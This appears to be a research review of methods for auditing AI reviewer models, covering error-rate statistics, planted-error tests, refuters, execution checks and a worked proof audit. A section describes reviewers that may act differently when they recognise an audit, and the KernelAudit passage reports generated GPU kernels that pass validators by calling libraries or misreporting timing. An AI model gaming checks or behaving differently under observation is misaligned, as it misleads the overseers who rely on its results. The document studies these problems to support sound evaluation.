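*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a stratified audit, which samples each kind of verdict separately. In the system it describes, an agent stores lessons from past tasks, and a reviewing model judges which tasks both succeeded and offer a reusable lesson. The researchers audited 800 verdicts, 100 for each of two models on each of four benchmarks. In every hundred, they aimed for 40 approvals, 32 rejections and 28 verdicts of "uncertain". Two of the researchers judged each case independently, agreed on 724 and settled the rest by discussion.

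They found 60 mistaken approvals, which is 7.5% of the sample, or about 19% of the approvals if the sample had the intended mix. Neither figure is the false acceptance rate, which also depends on how common each verdict is outside the sample. Wang and colleagues estimated that rate more directly, at 9.3%, by comparing 51,896 of the reviewer's decisions with the benchmarks' official results. This second check is far larger, but it covers only whether the task succeeded. The smaller audit also covered whether the evidence supported the result and whether the lesson would apply to other tasks.

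The researchers also traced the consequences of the 60 mistaken approvals. Other safeguards blocked 38 of the resulting lessons. Twelve of the remaining 22 influenced something an agent later did, and the researchers connected six with a failed task. Auditors who trace errors this far can see which ones matter most.

### How many cases are enough

A reviewer that catches every error in a small test may still approve a meaningful share of wrong solutions. If its true false acceptance rate is x, it catches all of n independent errors with probability (1 − x)^n. A reviewer that approves 5% of wrong solutions would therefore catch all 60 errors in a test with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. When a reviewer misses none of the n errors, the usual 95% upper bound on its false acceptance rate is the value of x for which this probability is 5%. That bound is roughly 3/n, or about 5% for 60 errors.

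The last column shows what this means for a reader if the reviewer approves 95% of correct solutions and 10% of all solutions are correct.

| Planted errors, none missed | Highest plausible false acceptance rate | Lowest plausible precision of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 43% |
| 60 | 5% | 68% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 91% |

Even if a reviewer catches all 60 errors in a test, nearly a third of the solutions it approves could still be wrong. A single miss would raise the upper bound on its false acceptance rate from 5% to nearly 8%. The same arithmetic applies when graders check the solutions a reviewer approved. Specialists accepted all 17 proofs that the QED system's reviewer had approved, but the reviewer's precision could still be as low as 84%.

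This calculation treats the errors as independent, but errors from the same paper or the same kind of problem may not be. For example, a reviewer that can't follow one paper's notation may miss every error in it. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole papers rather than individual errors. Even with 357 errors, the margins for one type of error in one field were often more than 10 percentage points either way. An auditor who wants separate rates for algebra and combinatorics needs enough cases in each.

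### Estimating how much work is correct

Once an auditor knows both error rates, the reviewer's approval rate gives an estimate of how much of the solver's work is correct. Write q for the share of solutions it approves and p for the share that are correct. The approved solutions consist of correct ones and wrong ones, so q = pβ + (1 − p)α. Solving for p gives the formula that Choi and colleagues use:

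p = (q − α) / (β − α).

Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of solutions, including 95% of correct ones and 40% of wrong ones. Then the share of solutions that are correct is p = (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%. Out of 1,000 solutions, about 727 are correct and 273 are wrong. The reviewer approves about 691 of the correct ones and 109 of the wrong ones, so about 14% of its approvals are mistaken.

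The answer depends heavily on two rates that the auditor has estimated from samples. Suppose the 95% rate comes from 57 approvals among 60 correct solutions, and the 40% rate from 24 approvals among 60 wrong ones. The 95% confidence intervals are then about 86% to 98% for the first rate and 29% to 53% for the second. The table shows how the answer changes when one rate moves to the end of its interval.

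| Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Estimated share correct | Approved solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 73% | 14% |
| 95% | 29% | 77% | 8% |
| 95% | 53% | 64% | 24% |
| 86% | 40% | 87% | 7% |
| 98% | 40% | 69% | 16% |

Choi and colleagues combine these uncertainties in one formula. If the reviewer has judged M solutions, and experts have labelled n₁ correct and n₀ wrong solutions to measure its error rates, the variance of the estimate is approximately

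[ q(1 − q)/M + p²β(1 − β)/n₁ + (1 − p)²α(1 − α)/n₀ ] / (β − α)².

With M = 1,000 and 60 solutions of each kind, this gives a 95% interval of about 62% to 83% for the share correct. Treating the two error rates as exact would give an interval of 68% to 77%, less than half as wide. More reviews would barely narrow the interval, because they shrink only the first of the three terms. Even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about 9.5 percentage points either way.

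A lenient reviewer makes the estimate unreliable because of the division by (β − α)². If the reviewer approves wrong solutions nearly as often as correct ones, a small error in either rate can change the estimate greatly. The method also assumes that the 120 labelled solutions resemble the 1,000 under review. If the planted errors are easier for the reviewer to catch than the solver's natural ones, the true share of correct solutions will be lower than the estimate.

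### When a model reviewer saves expert labels

Experts could simply grade a random sample of the solver's work instead of measuring the reviewer. In this example, 120 labels used that way would give an interval of about 65% to 81%, narrower than the one obtained with the reviewer's help. Choi and colleagues work out when the reviewer does help. They divide the number of labels that direct grading needs by the number needed to measure the reviewer, for the same precision and with unlimited free reviews:

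p(1 − p)(β − α)² / [ p√(β(1 − β)) + (1 − p)√(α(1 − α)) ]².

Using the reviewer takes fewer labels than direct grading if this ratio is above 1. In the example the ratio is 0.70, so using the reviewer takes about 1.4 times as many labels.

When half the solutions are correct, a reviewer that approves 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones has a ratio of 4.3, so it saves more than three quarters of the labels. When 95% of the solutions are correct, the same reviewer's ratio falls to 0.8, because a random sample already measures a very accurate solver well and the reviewer's mistakes add more uncertainty than its verdicts remove. As solvers improve, even good reviewers may stop saving labels in measuring a solver's accuracy.

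In Choi and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairs of models had a ratio above 1. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 reviewing the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. No pair had a ratio above 1 on MMMU-Pro, a harder test with images, where GPT-5.5 approved 84% of correct answers but also 40% of wrong ones.

The actual savings would probably be smaller still, because the formula assumes that the auditor can obtain correct and wrong solutions in the best proportions. In the worked example, only 27% of solutions are wrong, so experts would have to grade about 220 to find 60 natural failures. Those 220 labels would already be enough to estimate the share of solutions that are correct to within about 6 percentage points. Planting errors avoids this search, but it works only if planted errors are good substitutes for natural ones.

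The researchers also calculated how much a human label must cost before using a reviewer saves money. The thresholds for the six successful pairs ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. Experts spent over two hours on each solution in Hard2Verify, so for research mathematics the cost of running the reviewer would rarely be the obstacle, and its ability to tell correct work from incorrect work matters much more.

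Using a model to help choose the sample can also save some labels. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimate of the model's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample and 4.6 when they took equal numbers from each group. The method works even if the stated confidence is inaccurate as a probability, because it is used only to group the answers, and each group's accuracy is estimated from human labels.

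The reviewer's error rates still need to be measured. Choi and colleagues' calculation is about estimating the solver's overall accuracy, but someone deciding whether to trust a single approval needs to know the reviewer's error rates. A reviewer that doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to estimate a solver's accuracy may still be useful for choosing which solutions to read.

### The CRED benchmark

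Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) applied planted-error testing to economics in *Verifying the Verifiers*. From January to April 2026, their project at the University of Zurich used AI to produce 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, far more than people could check. They wanted models to check the papers, so they had to find out how reliable those models were.

They first wrote a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). It lists the serious errors that such a paper could contain, including mistakes in its account of the data, the statistical method or the results. They then measured each reviewer's recall, the share of known errors that it found. If failing to report an error counts as accepting it, recall is one minus the false acceptance rate for errors. The benchmark covered 80 configurations of models and settings, some of which pooled several models.

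Recall rose quickly, from about 30% for the first reasoning models in early 2025 to about 83% for the best models in February 2026. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to reach 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

These figures make much of the older evidence on how many errors models miss out of date, at least for the kinds of error in the codebook. But the 99% comes from papers with a single planted error, and recall fell when a paper contained several. This matters because flawed papers often have more than one mistake. Suppose a paper has three serious errors and a reviewer has an independent 80% chance of finding each. The reviewer will almost certainly find at least one and reject the paper. But it will find all three only 51% of the time, so if the author fixes only the errors listed in the review, the paper will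 still contain a serious error about half the time.

Zubeldia and colleagues, whose altered papers each contained four errors, found no sign that a severe error distracted reviewers from the others. But their test compared errors that appeared alongside mild errors with those that appeared alongside severe ones, so it doesn't show how well reviewers detect an error when it is the only one in a paper.

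The reviewers' stated confidence was also too poorly calibrated to show when a person could skip the check. If a reviewer is well calibrated, about 99% of its approvals made with 99% confidence are correct, so an economist could accept those and read only the rest. When the confidence figures are unreliable, someone has to measure the error rate among the most confident approvals separately. By the earlier arithmetic, showing that this rate is below 1% takes about 300 graded approvals without a mistake.

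A high recall figure also needs a false-alarm rate for the same model. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether reported errors were real, but the reports came from an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. The expert's judgements therefore don't show how often Codex 5.6 Sol raises false alarms.

*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes *The Economist*'s report that the two economists then ran an AI reviewer on their 1,000 papers. It reported errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. Many of the papers probably are badly flawed, but a reviewer that makes many checks can report errors even in a flawless paper. If it makes 100 independent checks on such a paper and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will report at least one error 63% of the time. Having experts check a random sample of the severe findings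 would show how far to trust the count of 842.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A planted error can leave clues that a natural one doesn't. For example, a correct solution to 3(x − 4) = 18 expands the bracket to 3x − 12 = 18 and concludes that x = 10. Someone planting an error might change only the first line, to 3x − 4 = 18. That line now contradicts the answer, because 3 × 10 − 4 is 26, not 18. A reviewer could notice the mismatch without knowing how to expand a bracket. A solver who really made the mistake would continue to x = 22/3, which is consistent with the wrong first line. An auditor can reduce this problem by having the solver continue from the planted error, so that later steps follow from it.

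Planted errors can also be harder than natural ones, since the auditor partly controls how hard they are. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything. Later versions deleted important information from the papers, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Together, the reviewers found 93 of the final 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Arslan likewise dropped one type of defect because both models caught it every time in a trial run. Excluding easy errors makes a test better at separating good reviewers from bad ones, but the resulting miss rate can't be used as the false acceptance rate in ordinary use.

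A reviewer's measured detection rate depends on the mix of errors in the test as well as their difficulty. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 80% of the planted numerical errors but only 18% of the citation errors, so its overall rate would be much higher on a test made up mostly of numerical errors. The detection rate for the same kind of error can also vary between fields. The same reviewer found 58% of the citation errors in the machine learning papers, apparently because it knew that literature better.

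An auditor who knows a reviewer's recall for each type of error can correct for the mix of errors. Litvak suggests dividing the number of errors of each type found in real work by the recall for that type. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 numerical errors and 5 omissions in a set of papers, and tests with planted errors show that it catches 80% of numerical errors and 10% of omissions. The papers would then contain about 25 numerical errors and 50 omissions, although the reviewer reported four times as many numerical errors as omissions. Litvak notes that the method fails when recall is zero. False alarms also inflate the estimate.

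Some planted errors can be used to estimate a reviewer's error rate without human labels. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tests a program that checks whether numbers in AI-written papers can be traced to the underlying results. The test estimates the program's rate of false certification by counting how many decoys, false values offset by 7, it certifies. The test is probably less informative about genuine results attached to the wrong claim, since those numbers do appear in the records.

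The safest approach is to run natural and planted errors through the same reviewer and compare its false acceptance rates. Tsui's small models usually recovered from planted errors in a user's message but rarely from their own natural mistakes presented in the same way. If an auditor finds a similar gap, they can still use planted errors to check whether an update has made the reviewer worse, but they need natural errors to measure how often it approves wrong work. Natural errors can also be paired with matching correct versions, which experts can make by repairing the flaw in a proof and leaving the rest unchanged.

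### Reviewers that recognise a test

A reviewer may also behave differently if it recognises an audit. A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, so the auditor has to measure whether suspicion affects its verdicts.

If reviewers make more effort when they recognise a test, an audit will understate how many wrong solutions they approve in normal use. Suspicion might also make them reject more solutions, whether right or wrong. Clean twins, which are correct versions of the wrong solutions, can separate the two effects. Both effects lead a reviewer to reject more wrong solutions, but only suspicion leads it to reject more of the correct ones.

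To measure the effect, an auditor can present matched sets of solutions with planted errors, along with error-free versions of the same solutions, in two settings. One is an obvious test, and the other mixes the cases into the reviewer's ordinary work at a low rate, with the usual prompt and file names. If the reviewer approves 20% of wrong solutions in the obvious test and 40% in ordinary work, the auditor needs about 80 planted errors in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing how many calculations the reviewer runs in each setting would also help, since a drop in effort might be detectable before a difference in verdicts.

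When an auditor grades a sample of past approvals, the reviewer cannot detect the test and behave differently, because the auditor picks the sample after the reviews are finished. The reviewer may still have treated some ordinary work as a test, but any effect this had on its reviews is part of the error rate that users face.

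## Testing whether a single approval is warranted

Error rates describe a reviewer's average performance, but someone with an approved proof also wants to know whether that approval is warranted. To find out, an auditor can change something and see whether the verdict changes as it should, or look for evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement.

### Reading the reviewer's input

The easiest test is to check the reviewer's input. Even a reviewer that judges well can approve wrong work if its input leaves something out.

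*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a system in which a language model split mathematical problems into smaller ones and a program checked the results. The program passed all 42 of its own tests, but in use the model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem, and sometimes the final answer never reached it. In one problem, the correct values of *a* were 0 and 2, but the model proposed only 2. The program substituted 2, found that it worked and approved the answer without checking for other solutions. Solving for the full set of values and comparing it with the proposed set exposes the omission.

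Although the checker had a perfect record in testing, the system that used it solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 test problems in three runs. The model working alone solved all 20 every time.

Comparing the reviewer's input with the original task takes minutes. The auditor should check that the input includes the full problem, the final answer and any definitions the problem relies on. A model can help. In its tests on research-level proofs, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* first checked whether the statement in the proof matched the assigned problem. These checks don't catch mistakes in the original problem.

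### Inserting an error

The auditor can also insert an error into one step of the approved solution and run the same review again. If the reviewer approves the altered version, its first approval is not evidence that the original step was right. If it rejects the altered version and identifies the error, it can recognise that error in that step. It may still have missed a subtler error there during the first review, or skipped the step.

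A planted error tests only whether the reviewer checks the step that contains it. Suppose a reviewer checks a random 60% of the steps each time it reads a proof. The probability that it would catch a planted error in each of five separate reviews is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so catching all five would make such partial checking unlikely. In a short proof, the auditor can alter every step in turn, which requires one review per step.

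As with any planted error, someone has to confirm that the altered step is really wrong. *FaithformBench* (2026) used a language model to make small changes meant to invalidate steps of mathematical reasoning, and estimated that about 2.2% of the changes left the step valid. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the model that plants an error in a paper also explains how a careful reader could confirm the error from that paper alone. A second model then discards changes that aren't real errors. An auditor working on a single proof should be able to say exactly why each altered step fails, ideally with a counterexample.

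A reviewer might also reject the altered version just because it looks odd. To rule this out, the auditor can make unusual but valid changes. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) does this with equations, for example by adding the same term to both sides or multiplying both by a nonzero constant. The reviewer should still approve the solution after these changes, but reject it when the auditor inserts an error. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports this pattern for a trained reviewer, whose confidence rose for correct variants of a solution and fell when the researchers changed a number or broke the logic.

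### Repeating the review

Repeating a review tests whether its verdict is stable. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) tested the language model that grades MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use software tools. The model graded each of 500 tasks twice, with identical input and at the setting meant to remove randomness, and its verdict changed on 72. Even a verdict decided by coin flip would match on both runs half the time, so probably at least 144 of the 500 verdicts were unstable.

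The stability of a model's verdicts varies with the model and the question. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each of 50 pairs of answers ten times and gave the same verdict every time for 80% of the pairs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times per case whether an agent that had left some of its material unexamined admitted it. All eight verdicts agreed in 705 of 774 cases (91%).

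A few repeated reviews can easily miss instability. If a reviewer would reject a solution one time in five, it will still approve it in all five of five repeats about a third of the time. With 14 repeats, that chance falls to about 4%. A single rejection usually gives the auditor a particular step to examine, though it doesn't show that the solution is wrong. Unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a reviewer that approves every solution would also produce it.

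The auditor can also reword the solution by renaming its variables or reordering independent steps. If this consistently changes the verdict, the verdict depended on the wording. The MCP-Atlas judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. But on 25 tasks it did not credit every claim in the reference answer even when given it word for word, so the rewording may explain only some of the rejections.

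The wording of the request can also change the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that two prompts with the same meaning produced different majority verdicts in 25% of the cases tested. This figure is probably higher than usual, because the judges were small, older models and the answers they compared were close in quality. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 runs. An auditor should therefore repeat each wording several times before attributing a changed verdict to the wording.

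### Deriving a step again

A reviewer that reads a step before judging it may simply follow the solver's reasoning. To prevent this, the auditor can open a new conversation, supply only the step's premises, ask what follows and compare the answer with the solver's. This takes about as much work as solving the step did. The new conversation should also leave out earlier verdicts and remarks such as "by a standard argument", because when other agents' conclusions were wrong, Arslan's auditor did much better without seeing them.

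A result can be correct even if it differs from a stronger agent's. *VeriEvolve* (2026) took 21 results that a system had accepted from a weaker agent on file-handling tasks and compared them with a stronger agent's results on the same tasks. Three of the accepted results were wrong, and all three differed from the stronger agent's. Ten of the 18 correct results also differed, mostly in harmless details of file content, so a difference was mainly a reason to look closer. The eight results that matched were all correct, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

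Agreement between two derivations counts for less if the same model does both, because it may repeat the same mistake. In early versions of the proof-writing system *QED*, the same model wrote and reviewed proofs in separate calls. The reviewer couldn't see the solver's working but still often missed subtle flaws, and the developers switched to a more independent reviewer.

Some steps also have no single right result. For example, two correct derivations can give different bounds. For such steps, the auditor can show the model the solver's claim without its argument and ask for a proof or a counterexample.

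### Verdicts that give the auditor something to check

The verdict "Step 4 is correct" gives an auditor nothing to test. The reviewer could be required to name the premises that step 4 uses and give a result that the auditor can recompute. If the verdict cites step 2 and the calculation 12 × 15 = 180, the auditor can confirm that step 2 supplies what step 4 needs and that the multiplication is right.

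A program can do some of this checking with very little compute. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes one that extracts identities from a model's reasoning as the model writes and checks them without calling another model. Such checks catch slips in calculation, but they can't establish that the solution addresses the right problem or starts from valid premises.

The reviewer also needs a way to report that it couldn't decide. Jenne and colleagues told their proof reviewer to treat the derivation as untrusted and allowed it to answer "inconclusive" if it could neither confirm the proof nor identify a decisive flaw. A reviewer that has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" may approve a proof it couldn't confirm.

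A proof is easier to audit if its premises are explicit before the review begins. Pseudo-formalization rewrites a proof in ordinary language as a set of small blocks, each containing its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The rewritten proof also records which blocks rely on which others. No block may rely on itself, either directly or through other blocks, because that would make the argument circular.

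The review then has four stages:

1. A model rewrites the proof. Its instructions forbid it to repair or strengthen the argument, and a further check compares each block with the original.
2. The model reviews each block separately, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct.
3. Another call to the model reads all the objections, dismisses those that are minor or that the rewriting caused, and gives a verdict.
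4. The process runs several times, and an objection that reaches the verdict in any run counts against the proof.

In one of the paper's examples, a solution to an Olympiad problem shows early on that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all the nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two statements are far enough apart in the original solution that a reader could miss the mistake. The rewritten version puts the earlier result beside the argument that misuses it, and the reviewer caught the mistake there.

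On Hard2Verify, the method raised fewer false alarms than a plain prompt while finding about as many wrong steps. The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. When the model reviewed the rewritten proof all at once instead of block by block, it still beat the plain prompt, so the rewriting itself helped. Judging each step of the original proof in a separate call did not have the same effect, since the model needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as the plain prompt found in one. Accepting every objection to a block without checking it made the method worse than the plain prompt, which shows that many of these objections are false alarms.

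The rewriting can also introduce or hide an error. Since a model compares the rewrite with the original, an auditor should read the original text of any step that matters.

**Evidence files.** *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) proposes a record that makes a coding agent's judgements easier to audit later. When a requirement is hard to test mechanically, such as displaying a warning prominently on every relevant form, the agent judges whether the program meets it and writes an evidence file containing its rationale and the inputs it used. In Matsakis's tool, Habeas Codicem, the inputs must include every function labelled as implementing the requirement and every test tied to it.

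An automatic check confirms that the file exists and that the inputs it lists still match the program. If someone changes a listed function, the check fails, and an agent has to review the requirement again. No program checks the rationale, but other agents can reread it later, and a better model may notice something the original agent overlooked.

The same idea would work for proofs. An approval of step 7 could list the exact text of lemma 2, so that any change to the lemma cancels the approval. This protects against outdated approvals, but it doesn't show that the reviewer used the inputs it listed. The auditor still needs to alter one of them and see whether the verdict changes.

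### Refuters and executed counterexamples

Another approach is to ask a second model, called a refuter, to prove the approval wrong. The refuter may look for errors where the reviewer didn't, particularly if it comes from another model family. But it also raises false objections that someone has to sort through. *Theorist Toolbox* points out that a failed attempt to break a claim doesn't certify it. The refuter may rely on the same false lemma as the solver, or test a claim numerically on a single random sample that happens to work.

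*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used refuters in a 31-day search for defects in software and technical standards. Each claim under review was that a defect existed, so approving it meant confirming the defect. The refuters received the claim without the reasoning of the agent arguing for it. The refuters and later checks eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 suspected defects.

The project's worst failure came before it adopted these rules. Ten agents unanimously confirmed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The flaw would have let an attacker learn about a secret key by sending altered messages and comparing the library's responses. Another agent then compiled the library and ran three test cases. The responses that were supposed to differ were identical, so the flaw didn't exist. All ten had assumed that any message with valid formatting would yield the real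 key, but only the original message does.

Unanimous rejection can be just as misleading. Agents dismissed a bug in the lcms2 library because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, assigned to look for ways to make the bug matter, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it, and the bug became a publicly recorded vulnerability. Agarwal didn't measure how many other real defects the refuters dismissed.

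A refuter's objection therefore needs checking too. The agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* must confirm a suspected error in a separate phase before rejecting a proof, and it can withdraw the objection. *Maestro* (2026), a system for developing formal proofs, is stricter. It treats a statement as false only if the proof checker has accepted either a proof of the exact negation or a case in which all the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails.

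Zhang, Bai and colleagues combined a refuter with execution to audit Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark in which a separate program grades each task. A language model acting as auditor read the code of 82 graders, reported suspected defects and wrote test solutions, some wrong but nearly right and others right but different from the expected solution. These graders aren't language models, but the same procedure could test a model reviewer.

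| Stage | Suspected defects |
|---|---|
| Reported by the auditor | 723 |
| Cited code that exists | 715 |
| Survived a refuter that saw only the report and the code | 158 |
| Counterexample executed against the real grader | 70 |
| Confirmed | 36 |

The researchers counted a defect as confirmed only if the grader gave the counterexample the score that the auditor had predicted. By this standard, 27 of the 82 graders accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. One grader for a data-processing task compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

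Of the other 34 counterexamples the researchers tried to run, two failed to show a defect, one didn't run, and 31 were inconclusive because the official solution didn't earn full marks in their setup. If every report that survived the refuter was right, 62 graders were defective. The true number is probably above 27, since 36 of the 38 clear results confirmed the auditor's prediction.

Execution takes more work than reading, because someone has to rebuild the conditions in which the solution runs. It also requires a claim concrete enough to test. A computer may need only seconds to check a counterexample to a statement about whole numbers, but it can't run a test of the objection that a proof is "not rigorous".

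### When the output looks right

Even after running the work, an auditor needs to check more than the output. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Developers ask language models to write faster kernels and use automatic validators to accept or reject the results. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song et al., 2026) audited six of these validators with 716 kernels. It tested three conditions: whether the output was correct, whether the kernel did the work itself, and whether the reported running time covered all of that work.

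Of the accepted kernels that the audit could decide, between 52% and 67% failed at least one condition, depending on the validator. Most failures concerned the second condition. For example, a task might require a new matrix-multiplication kernel, but the submitted program might call an existing library instead. The output is correct, so comparing outputs can't expose the problem, however precise the comparison.

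To detect it, Li and colleagues replaced the library's result with statistically similar random noise and ran the rest of the program. If the final output changed, the program had depended on the library. The earlier experiment that altered the numbers in a model's written checks used the same reasoning.

The range of 52% to 67% should be read with care because the collection included 60 control kernels that called a library on purpose, and the audit left 147 of the 716 kernels undecided. Li and colleagues also had people review 120 kernels without seeing the audit's verdicts. On the two main collections of generated kernels, the estimated share of accepted kernels that failed was 56% to 71% in the audit, depending on the validator, and 44% to 52% in the human review. Part of the gap arose because the human reviewers, unlike the audit, allowed library calls that the program openly declared.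 By either standard, a validator's approval was weak evidence that a kernel met its requirements.

### Who audits the auditor

An auditor can be wrong too, and a third model used to check it would also need checking. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested their auditor on two graders, one written to be correct and one with a planted defect. The auditor reported no problems in the first and found the defect in the second. The test was a sensible precaution, but two cases are too few to establish an error rate.

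Yin argues that such a chain must end in something whose errors are independent of the system under review. Another language model may not qualify, because it can share the solver's mistakes. In practice, a chain can end in one of three places.

**Execution.** Running a program shows what it does on a particular input, regardless of any model's verdict, but the test has to measure the right thing. One test in Agarwal's project seemed to confirm that the wolfSSL library leaked secret data, but the test had detected a value it had computed itself. Someone should read the test, or run it on a version of the program known to be free of the defect.

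Lean, a proof checker, can verify whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one.

Only an expert can settle some questions, such as what a problem was meant to ask or whether a gap is acceptable in the field. Experts also make mistakes. The two human reviewers in the KernelAudit study disagreed on 29 of the 120 kernels, and a third had to decide.

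Refuting a claim takes far fewer steps than confirming it. One valid counterexample disproves a general statement, and a reader can often check it by hand. Failed attempts to refute the statement don't prove it, however many there are, so confirming it takes a proof that an expert or a proof checker accepts.

How much checking is worthwhile also depends on how much work a mistake would waste. If an auditor thinks a proof still has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would waste 100 hours of work, even a check certain to find the mistake is worth at most five hours. The same 5% chance can justify formalising the whole proof if many others will build on the result.

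### A worked audit

Suppose a solver claims that if a and b are positive whole numbers and a² divides b³, then a divides b. It gives this proof:

1. Take any prime p. Suppose p appears r times in the factorisation of a and s times in that of b.
2. Since a² divides b³, 2r ≤ 3s, so r ≤ 1.5s.
3. Since r and s are whole numbers, r ≤ s.
4. This holds for every prime, so a divides b.

The reviewer approves all four steps. On step 3, it writes, "Correct. The exponents are integers, so the fractional part can be dropped." The reviewer's responses in this example are invented, but the arithmetic is real.

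The auditor first checks the input and finds that the reviewer received the full claim and all four steps. The reviewer approves the proof in five more reviews of the same text and in five reviews of a version with different letters. This consistency rules out luck as the reason for the first approval, but all the reviews could still share the same mistake.

Next, the auditor changes step 2 to "3r ≤ 2s, so r ≤ 2s/3". This is wrong, because a = b = 2 gives r = s = 1, and 3 is not at most 2. The reviewer rejects the changed step and gives the correct inequality. It approves a valid variant that writes the original inequality as 3s − 2r ≥ 0. Its approval of step 2 therefore seems to depend on the step's content.

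To test step 3, the auditor changes b³ to b⁵ throughout. Step 2 now gives r ≤ 2.5s, and the conclusion of step 3 is still r ≤ s. The altered claim is false, since 4² = 16 divides 2⁵ = 32 but 4 doesn't divide 2. The reviewer still approves step 3, with the same comment about dropping the fractional part. Its approval of the original step 3 is therefore unwarranted, because the reviewer accepts the same reasoning in a case where it fails. This doesn't yet show that the original step is wrong.

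The auditor then has a model derive the step again in a new conversation, without showing it the claim or the proof. The question is how large r can be if r and s are whole numbers and r ≤ 1.5s. For s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the answers are 0, 1, 3 and 4. Step 3 would allow only 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the lists first differ at s = 2, where r can be 3.

Meanwhile, a refuter from another model family receives only the claim. It first suggests a = 9 and b = 6. The auditor calculates that 9² = 81 does not divide 6³ = 216, so this pair doesn't meet the claim's condition and can't refute it. The refuter then suggests a = 8 and b = 4, the same pair that r = 3 and s = 2 give for the prime 2. Here 8² = 64 and 4³ = 64, so a² divides b³, but 8 doesn't divide 4. This pair disproves the claim, and anyone can check it without trusting either model.

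A quick numerical test could have missed the error, because the claim holds for b = 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10, and for every other b not divisible by the square of a prime. In those cases s is 0 or 1, so rounding 1.5s down gives s.

If the search had found no counterexample, the auditor would have treated step 3 as unreviewed and sent it to an expert or a proof checker. Because the search found one, the auditor rejects the claim rather than asking the solver for a better proof. If the larger argument only needs the claim for values of b that no prime divides more than once, the solver can add that condition and submit the new version for a fresh review. Otherwise, every later result that used the claim loses its approval too.
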